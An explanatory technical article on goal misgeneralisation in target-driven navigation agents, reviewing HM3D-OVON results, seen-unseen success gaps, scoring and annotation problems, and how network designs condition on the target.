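# Goal misgeneralisation in target-driven navigation agents: why performance drops on targets never seen in training

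## Navigation agents that are told their target

In target-driven navigation, an agent (a physical or simulated robot) starts somewhere in a building, receives a description of what it has to find, and must travel there using its camera. The description, called the *target*, can be a photograph, the name of an object such as "towel", or a position. Researchers train these agents on one set of targets and often test them on another. Agents usually succeed less often on *unseen targets*, those that were never the target in a training episode. The *seen-unseen gap* is the success rate on trained targets minus the success rate on unseen ones, in percentage points.

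An agent may perform worse on targets never seen in training because it no longer acts competently, or because it acts competently but heads for the wrong thing, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what the agent receives as input, how it learned, and what the test counts as success.

### A goal in the weights, a target in the input

Many agents that learn by trial and error receive no instructions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells that held one object to find, for instance a red cross. The input was a picture of the maze, and the actions were single steps up, down, left or right. Reaching the object earned a reward of +1 and ended the episode, every other step earned −0.1, and episodes ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached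 the object. The picture did not mark the red cross as the target. The agent went there only because training with this reward had adjusted the numbers in its network, called weights. Sending the same agent to a blue ring would take further training with a different reward.

This is a practical obstacle for a household robot, which would need new training for every new destination. Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016), in *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a network that took both the target and the current view as inputs. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, had already done something similar for value functions, which estimate future reward. Their value functions took a goal as well as a state, and generalised over both.

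The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its *policy*. For the maze agent one can write it π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A *target-conditioned policy* is π(a | s, g), where g is the target. Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with the bathroom to its left and the kitchen straight ahead. The state s is the same whatever the robot is looking for. With g = "towel", a good policy puts most of its probability on turning left; with g = "kettle", on moving forward. The target stays fixed for the whole episode and enters the policy again at every step, as in the set-up of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). (In practice s is rarely the full state of the world. It is the current camera picture, usually with some earlier ones.)

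Only the second kind of agent can receive as input a target g that appeared in no training episode. The network will still return a probability for every action, but those probabilities may be unrelated to g.

### Pictures, words and positions

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), written on behalf of a working group of navigation researchers, sorts targets into several types. The simplest is a position, such as the point (100, 300) in metres from the start. An agent that tracks its own movements exactly can calculate whether it has arrived without recognising anything.

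An image target can stand for a place. In the work of Zhu and colleagues, the agent had to reach the spot where the picture was taken and face the same direction as the camera. In *Learning Your Way Without Map or Compass*, Watkins-Valls, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave their agent eight pictures per target, one for every 45 degrees, so that it had a full panorama to compare with its surroundings. An image can also show an object, and the task may then be to find that specific object.

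When the target is an object category, the agent is given only a word, such as "chair", and can succeed by finding any instance. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, recommended defining the task this way, rather than as finding a specific chair, because it tests a more general understanding. This form of the task also requires the most of the agent, which has to search an unfamiliar home, keep track of where it has been, and recognise the object. Most recent work on unseen targets concerns this form. Its *open-vocabulary* version includes test categories that were never targets in training.

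### One episode, and two ways to train for it

*HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya et al., 2024) introduced a widely used open-vocabulary benchmark built from 3D scans of 181 real interiors, with 379 object categories as targets. An episode begins when the simulator puts the agent at a random point in a scan and names a category, say "bed". At least one bed is on the same floor, and the shortest route to the nearest one is between 1 and 30 metres long. At each time step the agent receives a colour image, a depth image, its displacement and heading relative to the start, and the word "bed". It then picks one of six actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt the camera up or down by 30 degrees, or STOP. The episode is a success if the agent calls STOP within 1 metre of a bed and within 500 steps, which is enough to walk about 125 metres without turning.

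*Modular systems* divide this work among separate parts, such as an object detector, a map and a route planner. An *end-to-end policy* is one trained network that maps observations and the target directly to actions. The end-to-end policies that Yokoyama and colleagues trained used only the colour image, the target word and the previous action, over the last 100 steps.

*Reinforcement learning* is one of the two main ways to train such a network. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its weights so that actions with good consequences become more probable. Zhu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for reaching the target and subtracted 0.01 per step. The HM3D-OVON reward is less sparse: the agent receives 2.5 for success and, at each of the remaining steps, the distance by which it has moved closer to the nearest target object, minus 0.01. The reward therefore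 depends on the target, and an agent only receives rewards for the targets in its training episodes.

In *imitation learning* the agent copies an expert. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, starts from recorded demonstrations for many targets and adjusts the weights to make the expert's action as probable as possible at each recorded step. It does this by maximising the average of log π(a | s, g) over the demonstrations. *Relay Policy Learning* (2019) presents this objective alongside its reinforcement-learning counterpart. The expert is often a program. The one used for HM3D-OVON walks to the edges of the explored area until a target object is within 3.5 metres, then takes the shortest path to it. In a variant called DAgger, the agent chooses its own movements and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the agent reaches. Some teams use imitation first and reinforcement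 learning afterwards.

According to Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *StopWatch*, by 2026 researchers commonly built navigation agents by using behaviour cloning to fine-tune a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Their own training data contained 3.1 million demonstrations.

### Success rate, SPL and the matter of stopping

The *success rate* (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its target under the rules of the test. It takes no account of how long the agent wandered about first. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

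$$\text{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \qquad c_i = S_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here N is the number of episodes, c_i is the score of episode i (never more than 1), S_i is 1 if that episode succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path to the target, and p_i is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose the shortest path in one episode is 6 metres and the agent succeeds after walking 8, so the episode scores 6/8 = 0.75. In a second episode, the agent walks straight towards the target but stops short and fails, so the episode scores 0. Over these two episodes, the success rate is 50% and the SPL is (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375.

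SPL has known weaknesses. For object categories, the shortest path leads to the nearest instance, so an agent that starts beside one chair and stops at a distant one succeeds with a low SPL. Batra and colleagues pointed out that an agent that narrowly misses the target after 30 metres scores zero, the same as one that never moved, and that turning on the spot does not lower the score. Liu and colleagues left SPL out of their main comparison because they considered the shortest path an unfair standard when the agent first has to search. Success rate is more useful than SPL for measuring the gap between seen and unseen targets, although the required distance to the target differs between tests (1 metre in HM3D-OVON, 0.36 metres in the position task of *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022)) and rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

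Tests also differ in how an episode ends. In some, including that of Zhu and colleagues, the environment ends the episode as soon as the agent reaches its target. In others, the agent must call STOP itself. If an agent looking for a towel walks past it without reacting, it succeeds under the first rule but fails under the second unless it comes back and stops. Anderson and colleagues argued for the second rule because the first cannot distinguish an agent that found its target from one that reached it by chance.

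In *Visual Semantic Navigation using Scene Priors*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested agents on the same task under two rules: either the environment signalled arrival at the target, or the agent had to decide for itself when to stop. In new rooms with new object categories, their best model succeeded in 64.9% of episodes under the first rule and 8.5% under the second. They trained a separate model for each rule, so scoring alone does not explain the difference. An agent that moved at random succeeded in 41.0% of episodes under the first rule and 2.6% under the second (partly, no doubt, because a random STOP cuts many of its episodes short). A good success rate when the environment signals arrival may therefore be weak evidence that the agent was looking for anything.

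The two rules still give very different results for current agents. On categories outside its training targets, an end-to-end policy that Liu and colleagues examined came within 0.25 metres of the target in 76% of episodes and succeeded in 52%. Some researchers routinely report both numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines both the ordinary success rate and an *oracle success rate*, which counts every episode in which the agent was close enough at any moment.

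### New scenes, new instances, new targets

A test episode can be new in three ways. The scene is new if the agent has never been in that building. The instance is new if "chair" was a target in training but this particular chair was not there. The target is new if no training episode sent the agent to that kind of object, such as a toaster. An unseen target may still have been visible in every training kitchen, and a vision-language model's pretraining data may well have included thousands of examples of it.

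All test episodes in HM3D-OVON use scenes and object instances that did not appear in training. The "val seen" group has 79 target categories that were also targets in training. The "val unseen" group has 49 categories that were not targets in training and are not close in meaning to any that were. A third group has 50 near-synonyms of training targets, such as "sofa" where training had "couch". Because scenes and instances are new in both "val seen" and "val unseen", the difference in performance between them comes close to isolating the effect of a new target category. The comparison is imperfect because the groups contain different objects, and some objects are harder to find than others regardless of what the agent trained on.

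Other tests change the target but keep the building. Watkins-Valls and colleagues tried new image targets only in environments that the agent knew from training. They argued that a person with only a photograph of a room in an unfamiliar building could not walk there efficiently either. Yang and colleagues tested all four combinations of old and new rooms with old and new object categories. A success rate "on unseen targets" can come from any of these designs, so it is worth checking which one was used before drawing conclusions from it.

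### Lost skill or wrong goal

A household robot might learn to fetch mugs in homes where they always stand beside the sink, then be asked for one in a flat where they stand on a shelf in the living room. If it bumps into the door frame, circles in the hallway and gets nowhere, that is a *capability failure*, because it no longer acts competently in the new setting. If it crosses the flat without touching anything and stops at the sink, that is *goal misgeneralisation*, because it still navigates competently but goes to the wrong place. The spot beside the sink is a *proxy goal*, an objective that coincided with the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formally defines goal misgeneralisation and describes it with a similar example, an agent that still avoids obstacles but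 navigates to the wrong place.

The distinction matters in practice because a fix for one failure can worsen the other. Better planning helps a robot that gets lost in the hallway, but it may do harm if the robot is heading for the sink, since the robot would then pursue the wrong goal more competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about planning agents in general. Langosco and colleagues add that incompetence risks only accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

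When an agent fails on an unseen target, it is often hard to classify the failure as either a capability failure or goal misgeneralisation. An agent told to find a toaster may search the rooms well, pass the toaster, and carry on until its 500 steps run out. It can navigate, but it may lack a different capability, recognising a toaster. It also does not seem to be pursuing another goal. The case for goal misgeneralisation would be stronger if it stopped in front of the microwave every time.

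## How much performance drops on unseen targets

Published performance gaps between seen and unseen targets range from more than 30 percentage points to almost nothing, and at least one agent did better on targets it had never trained on. Some of that spread reflects real differences between agents, and the rest comes from the choice of test objects, the distance at which a stop counts as a success, and mistakes in the object labels. Most of the recent figures come from HM3D-OVON, so they depend on how Yokoyama and colleagues picked its unseen targets.

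### How HM3D-OVON divides its targets

Two earlier benchmarks built on scans of real homes had 6 and 21 target categories, and each used the same list in training and testing. They could test agents in new buildings but not on new kinds of target. Yokoyama and colleagues randomly held out about a quarter of their 379 categories, leaving 280 as training targets. They also reserved 36 of the 181 scans for testing.

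They then sorted the withheld categories by how close each was in meaning to something in the training list. For this they used SentenceBERT, a network that turns a piece of text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity score of a withheld category c is

$$s(c) = \max_{t \in T} \frac{e(c) \cdot e(t)}{\lVert e(c) \rVert \, \lVert e(t) \rVert}$$

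where T is the set of training categories and e(c) is the embedding of the name c. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Only the closest training category counts, so "sofa" scores high because "couch" is in the training list, however little it has to do with "towel". Withheld categories that scored between 0.68 and 0.96 became the near-synonyms, and those between 0.45 and 0.68 became "val unseen".

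SentenceBERT compares only names, so an object in "val unseen" may look very much like a trained target with an unrelated name. The 0.68 threshold also divides a continuous scale, and some categories on either side of it have nearly equal similarity.

### The first results, from 2024

DAgRL, which learned by imitation (DAgger) and then by reinforcement learning, was the best end-to-end policy that Yokoyama and colleagues trained without outside help. It succeeded in 41.3% of episodes with trained targets, 29.4% with near-synonyms of trained targets and 18.3% with unseen targets. The 11.9-point drop on near-synonyms is about half of the 23.0-point drop on unseen targets. Many near-synonyms are different words for objects that the agent had learned to find, which suggests that part of the drop comes from the change of word rather than the object.

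They compared DAgRL with VLFM, a modular system that builds a map from its depth camera and its own movements and uses a vision-language model to rate how promising each unexplored area is for finding the target. When an object detector detects the target, a separate policy moves the agent to that position and stops. VLFM succeeded in 35.2% of episodes with targets DAgRL had trained on, 32.4% with near-synonyms and 35.2% with unseen targets. Its success rate was 6.1 points lower than DAgRL's on trained targets, 3.0 points higher on near-synonyms and almost twice as high on unseen targets.

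Some of the "unseen" targets in this comparison may not have been new to VLFM. Its detector was trained on far more object classes than HM3D-OVON's training list contains, and Yokoyama and colleagues note that the detector's classes may include some of the test categories.

They also built a hybrid in which DAgRL explored until the same detector identified the target. It scored 38.5% on trained targets, 39.0% on near-synonyms and 37.1% on unseen ones. Adding the detector lowered the score by 2.8 points on trained targets and raised it by 18.8 on unseen ones, narrowing the gap between them to 1.4 points. So an agent could nearly close the gap in 2024 while still failing more than 60% of the time.

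*Beyond Transformers* (2026) used DAgRL's two training stages, with 150 million steps of DAgger and 100 million of reinforcement learning, to compare newer network designs on all three groups of targets.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

The table below gives success rates in percent under the scoring each evaluator treated as standard. The developers' figures come from a comparison in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026). Liu and colleagues obtained the other figures in October 2026 by running publicly released systems on the same episodes. MTU3D also uses depth or odometry, and the other systems are fine-tuned vision-language models.

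| System | Trained targets | Unseen targets | Gap | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTU3D | 55.0 | 40.8 | 14.2 | its developers |
| NavFoM | 40.1 | 45.2 | −5.1 | its developers |
| ABot-N0 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 1.3 | its developers |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 57.7 | 53.1 | 4.6 | its developers |
| Uni-NaVid | 41.3 | 39.5 | 1.8 | its developers |
| Uni-NaVid | 35.4 | 32.1 | 3.3 | Liu and colleagues |
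| Nav-R² | 39.6 | 27.4 | 12.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| LightNav-0 | 52.0 | 47.5 | 4.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| StopWatch | 60.4 | 53.9 | 6.5 | Liu and colleagues (own system) |

The best systems now find unseen targets in about 54% of episodes, three times DAgRL's rate, and most of the gaps are below 7 points. ABot-N0 is the usual example of a closed gap, with a drop of 1.3 points and 55.4% on near-synonyms. If each group had the standard 3,000 episodes, a difference of up to about 2.5 points could easily arise by chance at these success rates, so 1.3 is not distinguishable from zero. (The real uncertainty is larger, since the episodes share 36 buildings and the unseen group has only 49 categories.)

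Uni-NaVid appears twice because the two evaluations disagree. When Liu and colleagues tested it, it scored 5.9 points lower on trained targets and 7.4 points lower on unseen ones than its developers had reported. The older systems scored higher in their tests than previously reported. VLFM rose from 35.2% on both groups to 40.0% on trained targets and 39.0% on unseen ones, and DAgRL rose from 41.3% to 44.8% on trained targets and from 18.3% to 21.0% on unseen ones. These shifts are as large as most of the gaps in the table, so subtracting one team's figure for unseen targets from another team's figure for trained ones would be meaningless, and even ranking systems tested by different teams is risky.

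One reason for such disagreements is that studies differ in how close to the target an agent must stop to succeed. Yokoyama and colleagues defined success as stopping within 1 metre of the object. *LocalNav* (2026) describes the standard rule as stopping within 0.25 metres of a *viewpoint*, a spot from which the object is visible. *SuperNav* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored its own system at both 0.25 metres and 1 metre from a viewpoint, on 120 episodes with unseen targets. The system succeeded in 68.3% of episodes under the strict rule and 73.3% under the loose one. For a version without written guidance on how to search and when to finish, the rates were 35.0% and 54.2%, so the scoring rule alone made a difference of 19 points.

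The seen-unseen gap can't be computed for SuperNav, which connects a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to navigation tools without any fine-tuning for navigation. SuperNav has no training targets, so every target is equally new to its navigation. Replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with GPT-6 Astra raised the two rates to 71.7% and 79.2%, but with only 120 episodes, each rate could be off by about 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also note that other systems' published scores come from different subsets and protocols.

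The length of the search also affects scores. ABot-N0 scores 54% to 55% on the full benchmark and 73.2% on a short-horizon version. *ABot-N1* (2026) reports 84.9% for ABot-N0's successor on the short-horizon version, so most of the difference between 54% and 85% comes from the easier test.

A target in "val unseen" may not be new to every system in the table. Qwen-RobotNav generated exploration routes through scanned homes and had a vision-language model name an object at the end of each route as the goal. Unless someone filters the names, such a procedure can turn a "val unseen" category into a training target. An agent's training targets may therefore go beyond the benchmark's list of 280 training categories.

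### Visible in training or never there at all

*Leveraging Unknown Objects to Construct Labeled-Unlabeled Meta-Relationships for Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates test targets that were in the training rooms but never served as targets there from those that were absent from the training rooms, a distinction HM3D-OVON does not make. Zheng, Li and colleagues edited the rooms in AI2-THOR and RoboTHOR, two simulators of furnished rooms, so that each object class fell into one of three sets. *Known* objects were in the training rooms and served as targets under their names. *Unknown* objects were in the training rooms but had no labels. *Unseen* objects appeared only in the validation and test rooms. All tests took place in new rooms, and an episode counted as a success if the agent ended it within 1.5 metres of the target with the target in view.

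The baseline agent received the camera image, a description of the target and the output of a detector trained only on the known classes. All its training targets were known objects. In AI2-THOR it succeeded in 52.2% of episodes with known targets, 20.8% with unknown ones and 18.5% with unseen ones. In RoboTHOR the figures were 42.5%, 17.6% and 16.7%. These results suggest that seeing an object during training helps very little if the agent never has to navigate to it. The success rate for unknown targets was only 2.3 points higher than for unseen ones in AI2-THOR and 0.9 points higher in RoboTHOR. The gap between known and unknown targets was more than ten times as large in both simulators.

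Training on the target may not explain all of that larger difference, because known targets had other advantages. The agent received their names, and its detector could recognise them. An unknown or unseen target was described to the agent only as an "unlabelled object" with a few attributes, such as "big", "ceramic" and "receptacle", and the detector did not help the agent find it.

A further experiment in the same study at least partly separates these. Zheng and colleagues trained the baseline with unknown objects as additional targets, still described only by attributes. Success on unknown objects rose from 20.8% to 29.3%. Success on unseen objects, which were still absent from training, rose slightly more, from 18.5% to 28.0%. Success on known objects fell slightly, from 52.2% to 49.4%.

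After the extra training, in which the unknown objects had been targets, the agent performed only 1.3 points better on them than on objects that had never been in a training room, and still 20 points worse than on the known objects. The extra training seems to have given the agent general practice in using attribute descriptions, which helped with any object described that way. The remaining 20 points would then come from the names, the detector, or the objects themselves being harder to find.

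Zheng and colleagues' complete system also generates images of the unlabelled target and learns which objects tend to appear together. In AI2-THOR, its success rate was 50.7% for known objects, 40.4% for unknown objects and 38.5% for unseen ones. Much of this success came from targets close to the starting point. When the shortest route was at least five steps, the rates fell to 14.5% for unknown objects and 11.8% for unseen ones.

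The study also illustrates some failures of the baseline. In one episode, the agent had to find a knife but ended its search at some bread, a known object. Here the agent went confidently to a familiar target instead of the requested one, though the study illustrates too few episodes to show how often this happened.

### Are the unseen targets simply harder to find?

Zheng and colleagues tested an agent that walked and stopped at random. In AI2-THOR, it succeeded in 4.5% of episodes with known targets, 0.8% with unknown targets and 0% with unseen targets. In RoboTHOR, it succeeded in 2.6% of episodes with known targets and 0% with unknown or unseen targets.

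A random walker has learned nothing about any target, so its success depends only on factors such as the objects' size, number and placement. Its success rate was more than five times as high for known objects as for unseen ones, so part of the baseline's 33.7-point gap between them must reflect easier objects. Subtracting the random walker's scores would remove 4.5 points from the gap, but this correction is probably too small, because a large, centrally placed object is also easier to spot for an agent that is looking for it. Zheng and colleagues name size, visibility and placement as important influences on their results.

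For HM3D-OVON, VLFM is a better control than a random walker because it searches competently and was not trained on either group of targets. Its success rates on the two groups were identical in 2024 and 1 point apart when Liu and colleagues ran it again. If objects in the unseen categories were much smaller or better hidden, VLFM should have done worse on them. DAgRL had a gap of 23.8 points on the same episodes. Harder objects can explain very little of that gap, unless VLFM's detector was especially good at the unseen categories and this offset their difficulty.

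The same comparison helps explain why NavFoM's success was 5.1 points higher on unseen targets. Training on a target should not make it harder to find, and the difference is too large to be chance over 3,000 episodes. More likely, the categories differ in difficulty in ways that affect NavFoM but not VLFM. If such differences can make one agent's success 5 points higher on unseen targets than on seen ones, they can also hide a real 5-point drop in another agent.

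### Why weak agents have small gaps

A small gap between success rates on seen and unseen targets is a good sign only if the agent's success rate is also high. An agent that succeeds in 10% of episodes with seen targets can drop by at most 10 percentage points on unseen ones. An agent that ignores its target and wanders will show no gap if seen and unseen targets are equally easy to find by chance.

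Among the end-to-end policies that Yokoyama and colleagues trained, the weakest navigator had the smallest gap between trained and unseen targets, so judging by the gap would rank it as the best at generalising. Plain behaviour cloning scored 11.1% on trained targets and 5.4% on unseen ones, a gap of 5.7 points. DAgger alone scored 18.1% and 10.2%, a gap of 7.9. Behaviour cloning followed by reinforcement learning scored 20.2% and 8.0%, a gap of 12.2, and DAgRL had a gap of 23.0.

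As a share of their success rate on trained targets, all four methods lost roughly half on unseen targets: behaviour cloning lost 51%, DAgger 44%, the mixed method 60% and DAgRL 56%. The better policies started from higher success rates, so they had more to lose, and there is no sign that they were much worse at transferring to unseen targets.

It is a mistake to credit an agent for a small gap between trained and unseen targets when it is worse at finding both. In Zheng and colleagues' RoboTHOR tests, the scene-prior method of Yang and colleagues found trained targets in 20.2% of episodes and unseen ones in 13.2%, a gap of 7.0 points. The baseline had a gap of 25.8 points, but it did better on both, with 42.5% and 16.7%.

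### Labelling errors

An episode can also end in failure because the dataset's annotations are faulty. Liu and colleagues found two defects in the annotations of HM3D-OVON. Object names are inconsistent, so an agent looking for a couch could stop at one and fail because the annotation called it a "sofa". Some annotations are also mistaken, either because a visible object has no label or because a label sends the agent to something that is not the target.

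Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 raw labels into 540 object classes and accepted any instance of the right class. They checked for annotation errors by comparing the annotations with rendered images by hand, and removed episodes whose target had repeated errors in the episode's building. This audit removed 23% of the episodes with unseen targets. After all exclusions, 2,309 of the 3,000 unseen-target episodes and 1,937 of the 3,000 trained-target episodes remained. The researchers also required the agent to stop within 0.25 metres of a spot from which the object fills more than 5% of the image.

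The expert program that produced the training demonstrations had access to the objects' true positions. It succeeded in 72% of unseen-target episodes under the official scoring and 96% under the corrected scoring. StopWatch's official success rate of 53.9% is therefore much closer to the practical maximum, about 72%, than it looks.

The table compares the gaps under both kinds of scoring, all from the tests by Liu and colleagues.

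| System | Official gap | Corrected, trained targets | Corrected, unseen targets | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | 23.8 | 60.7 | 26.0 | 34.7 |
| Nav-R² | 12.2 | 51.6 | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| StopWatch | 6.5 | 77.6 | 69.6 | 8.0 |
| LightNav-0 | 4.5 | 67.4 | 60.8 | 6.6 |
| Uni-NaVid | 3.3 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 5.4 |
| VLFM | 1.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 0.8 |

On unseen targets, the correction added 5 points to DAgRL's success rate, 13 to LightNav-0's and 16 to StopWatch's. Stronger agents generally gain more because they make more valid stops that the official scoring rejects, though VLFM's gain of 14 points is larger than its rank would suggest. The order of the six systems on unseen targets is the same under both kinds of scoring. Liu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since their own system leads the table, but it also leads under the official scoring. Its lead over LightNav-0 on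 unseen targets is 6.4 points under the official scoring and 8.8 under the corrected scoring.

More surprisingly, the gap grew for every system in the table except VLFM, because labelling errors had made it look smaller. Suppose an agent would succeed in 80% of episodes with trained targets and 60% with unseen ones, but labelling errors make a quarter of all episodes impossible to win. Its scores fall to 60% and 45%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. The relative drop stays at 25%, which is a second reason to look at it. In the actual data, the relative drop changes little for most systems: from 53% to 57% for DAgRL, from 9% to 10% for LightNav-0, and from 11% to 10% for StopWatch.

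The inconsistent names may also have exaggerated DAgRL's 2024 drop on near-synonyms. The official scoring counted a failure if the target was "sofa" and the agent stopped at a sofa labelled "couch", and the near-synonym group consists of such words. Liu and colleagues did not rescore this group, so nobody knows how much of the 11.9-point drop would remain.

They ran one more test that bears on whether the two main groups are equally hard. They gave their policy the true names of the objects in view and the true distance to the target, so it no longer had to recognise anything. Under the official scoring, this agent succeeded in 79.6% of episodes with trained targets and 72.6% with unseen ones. Under the corrected scoring, it succeeded in 92.8% and 91.6%. Most of the 7-point gap under the official scoring therefore came from the scoring and the labels, and an agent that knows what it is looking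 at finds unseen targets about as easily as trained ones.

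## How the target enters the network and why new targets can fail

The gap nearly vanished when Liu and colleagues' agent no longer had to recognise anything, so most of it must arise where a network relates the target to the camera image. How well a network does this for a new target depends partly on where the target enters the network and how later layers process it. Zhu and colleagues' network is a good starting point because it is simple and many later studies used it as their baseline.

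### From two pictures to an action

The network receives recent camera pictures and a picture of the target, and processes them in five steps.

1. ResNet-50, a network pretrained to classify photographs, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. Its weights are frozen, so navigation training never changes them. The agent's current state consists of its last four pictures.
2. A trainable layer turns the numbers for the current state into an embedding of 512 numbers. The same layer, with the same weights, does this for the target. A network with two streams that share weights is called *siamese*.
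3. The two embeddings, placed end to end, make 1,024 numbers. A fusion layer turns these into 512.
4. Two more layers follow, and every training scene has its own copy of them.
5. The output is a probability for each of four actions (forward, backward, turn left, turn right) and one value, an estimate of future reward. The training algorithm uses the value to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

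Every training episode adjusts the shared layers, but only episodes in a given room adjust that room's own layers. With room-specific layers, the agent took an average of 211 steps to reach trained targets, compared with 582 when all rooms shared one set of layers. The shortest paths averaged 18 steps, and a random walk took 2,744. But a new room has no layers of its own until the agent trains there. When Zhu and colleagues tested the version without room-specific layers in new rooms, it did worse than chance.

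The fusion step matters most for new targets. Multiplying two joined vectors by one weight matrix is the same as multiplying each by its own matrix and adding the results, so the fusion layer computes

$$h = \sigma\big(W_s\, e(s) + W_g\, e(g) + b\big)$$

where e(s) and e(g) are the embeddings of the state and the target, W_s, W_g and b are learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Nothing here subtracts one embedding from the other or measures how similar they are. The network can learn to do that in this layer and the ones above, but it doesn't have to. W_g has also only ever received the embeddings of trained targets, even though the projection before it has processed pictures from all over the room.

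### Telling targets apart without locating them

Zhu and colleagues note that with finitely many targets, the policy can work like a mixture in which the target g merely "indexes the right set of parameters". A network trained on 100 targets could behave like 100 separate policies and a switch that selects among them. The switch would only need to distinguish the trained targets, which is easier than working out where each of them is. Given a new target, it would select whichever policy, or blend of policies, the new embedding happened to trigger.

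They hoped to avoid this by projecting states and targets into one embedding space that preserves the spatial relations between places. A new target's embedding would then be close to those of neighbouring places, and the agent could use what it had learned about them. To check, they compared distances between embeddings with distances in the room and found a correlation of 0.62, so the embeddings do carry information about location. However, pictures taken close together also look alike, so some correlation might exist without any navigation training. The correlation also describes only the embeddings, and the later layers could still use them just to switch between behaviours learned for particular targets.

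A small example shows why training may not settle the matter. Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and an agent that trains with targets 1 and 5. Two rules would serve it equally well:

- the *switch rule*: go right if the target is 5, otherwise go left;
- the *approach rule*: move towards g.

In training, both rules give the same action in every cell and earn the same reward, so more episodes with these two targets cannot distinguish between them. If the agent is then given target 3 and starts in cell 2, the approach rule takes it to cell 3, but the switch rule takes it straight to cell 1, where it used to earn rewards.

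The switch rule can still produce a respectable success rate. If the target is cell 3 and the agent starts in cell 4 or 5, it passes through the target on its way to cell 1, which counts as a success if the episode ends on arrival. Over all starts for targets 2, 3 and 4, the switch rule succeeds in 6 of 12 cases. If the agent has to call STOP itself and has learned to do so only at the ends of the corridor, it fails in all 12.

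There are also rules in between. Suppose the agent receives s and g as numbers and goes right whenever

$$(g - 3) - a\,(s - 3) > 0$$

With a = 1 this reduces to g > s, the approach rule. With a = 0 the agent's position has no effect, which gives a version of the switch rule, "right for targets above 3, otherwise left". Every value of a from 0 to 1 gives perfect behaviour on targets 1 and 5. But an agent in cell 1 with target 2 moves towards the target only if a is greater than ½. The training reward doesn't push a above ½, so the outcome depends on the network's design, its initial weights and the details of the learning algorithm.

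Adding target 3 to the training set would rule out the switch rule, because the correct action for target 3 depends on where the agent is. This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, who found that success on new targets rose with the number of targets used in training. The problem is harder with real pictures than in the corridor, because a photograph of a sink has no number that places it between the door and the bath.

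### Splitting the value function

Many agents learn a value function Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s when the target is g, with later rewards counting for less. They choose actions with high values. Usually, a single network takes s, a and g together as one input. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, explain why such a network may fail on new combinations of familiar parts. If it has trained on action A with target A and on action B with target B, both in the same state, it may still give a poor estimate for action A with target B. In the corridor, the agent has learned from episodes with target 5 that a step to the right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, but the network may have learned this only for target 5.

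Schaul and colleagues had already tried a split design, which they called a two-stream architecture. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, it is

$$Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) \cdot \phi(g)$$

One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers f, and another turns the target into an equally long list φ. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. For the corridor, let s′ be the cell the agent reaches with its next step, and score the step by minus the squared distance that remains:

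$$-(s' - g)^2 = -s'^2 + 2s'g - g^2 = (-s'^2,\; 2s',\; -1) \cdot (1,\; g,\; g^2)$$

For target 3, φ should be (1, 3, 9). From cell 2, a step right then scores −9 + 18 − 9 = 0 and a step left scores −1 + 6 − 9 = −4, so the agent goes right without having to relearn anything about its own movements.

However, the network that computes φ(3) only had to output (1, 1, 1) for target 1 and (1, 5, 25) for target 5 during training. If it also outputs (1, 1, 1) for target 3, left scores 0, right scores −4, and the agent walks to cell 1. Splitting the function helps with new combinations of parts seen in training, but this benefit doesn't extend to a target that was never trained.

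Schaul and colleagues arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then factored the table into a short list of numbers for each state and each goal. They trained one network to reproduce the state lists and another to reproduce the goal lists. On a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than training both networks directly. When a random half of the cells served as training goals, the estimated values for the other half were good enough to be useful. In a harder test, they trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24% on a scale where 0% is random movement and 100% is optimal. The training data included states in the fourth room but no goals there, and the two networks shared features so that knowledge of those states could carry over to goals. Zhu and colleagues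 hoped for similar transfer from their shared embedding. In both of Schaul and colleagues' tests, the networks learned from correct values, which is easier than learning from rewards.

Hong and colleagues argue that φ(g) is too limited, since it is the same list wherever the agent stands. If there is a wall between the agent and its target, the best direction changes from place to place, and f alone has to account for that. Their bilinear value network therefore gives the state to both parts:

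$$Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) \cdot \phi(s, g)$$

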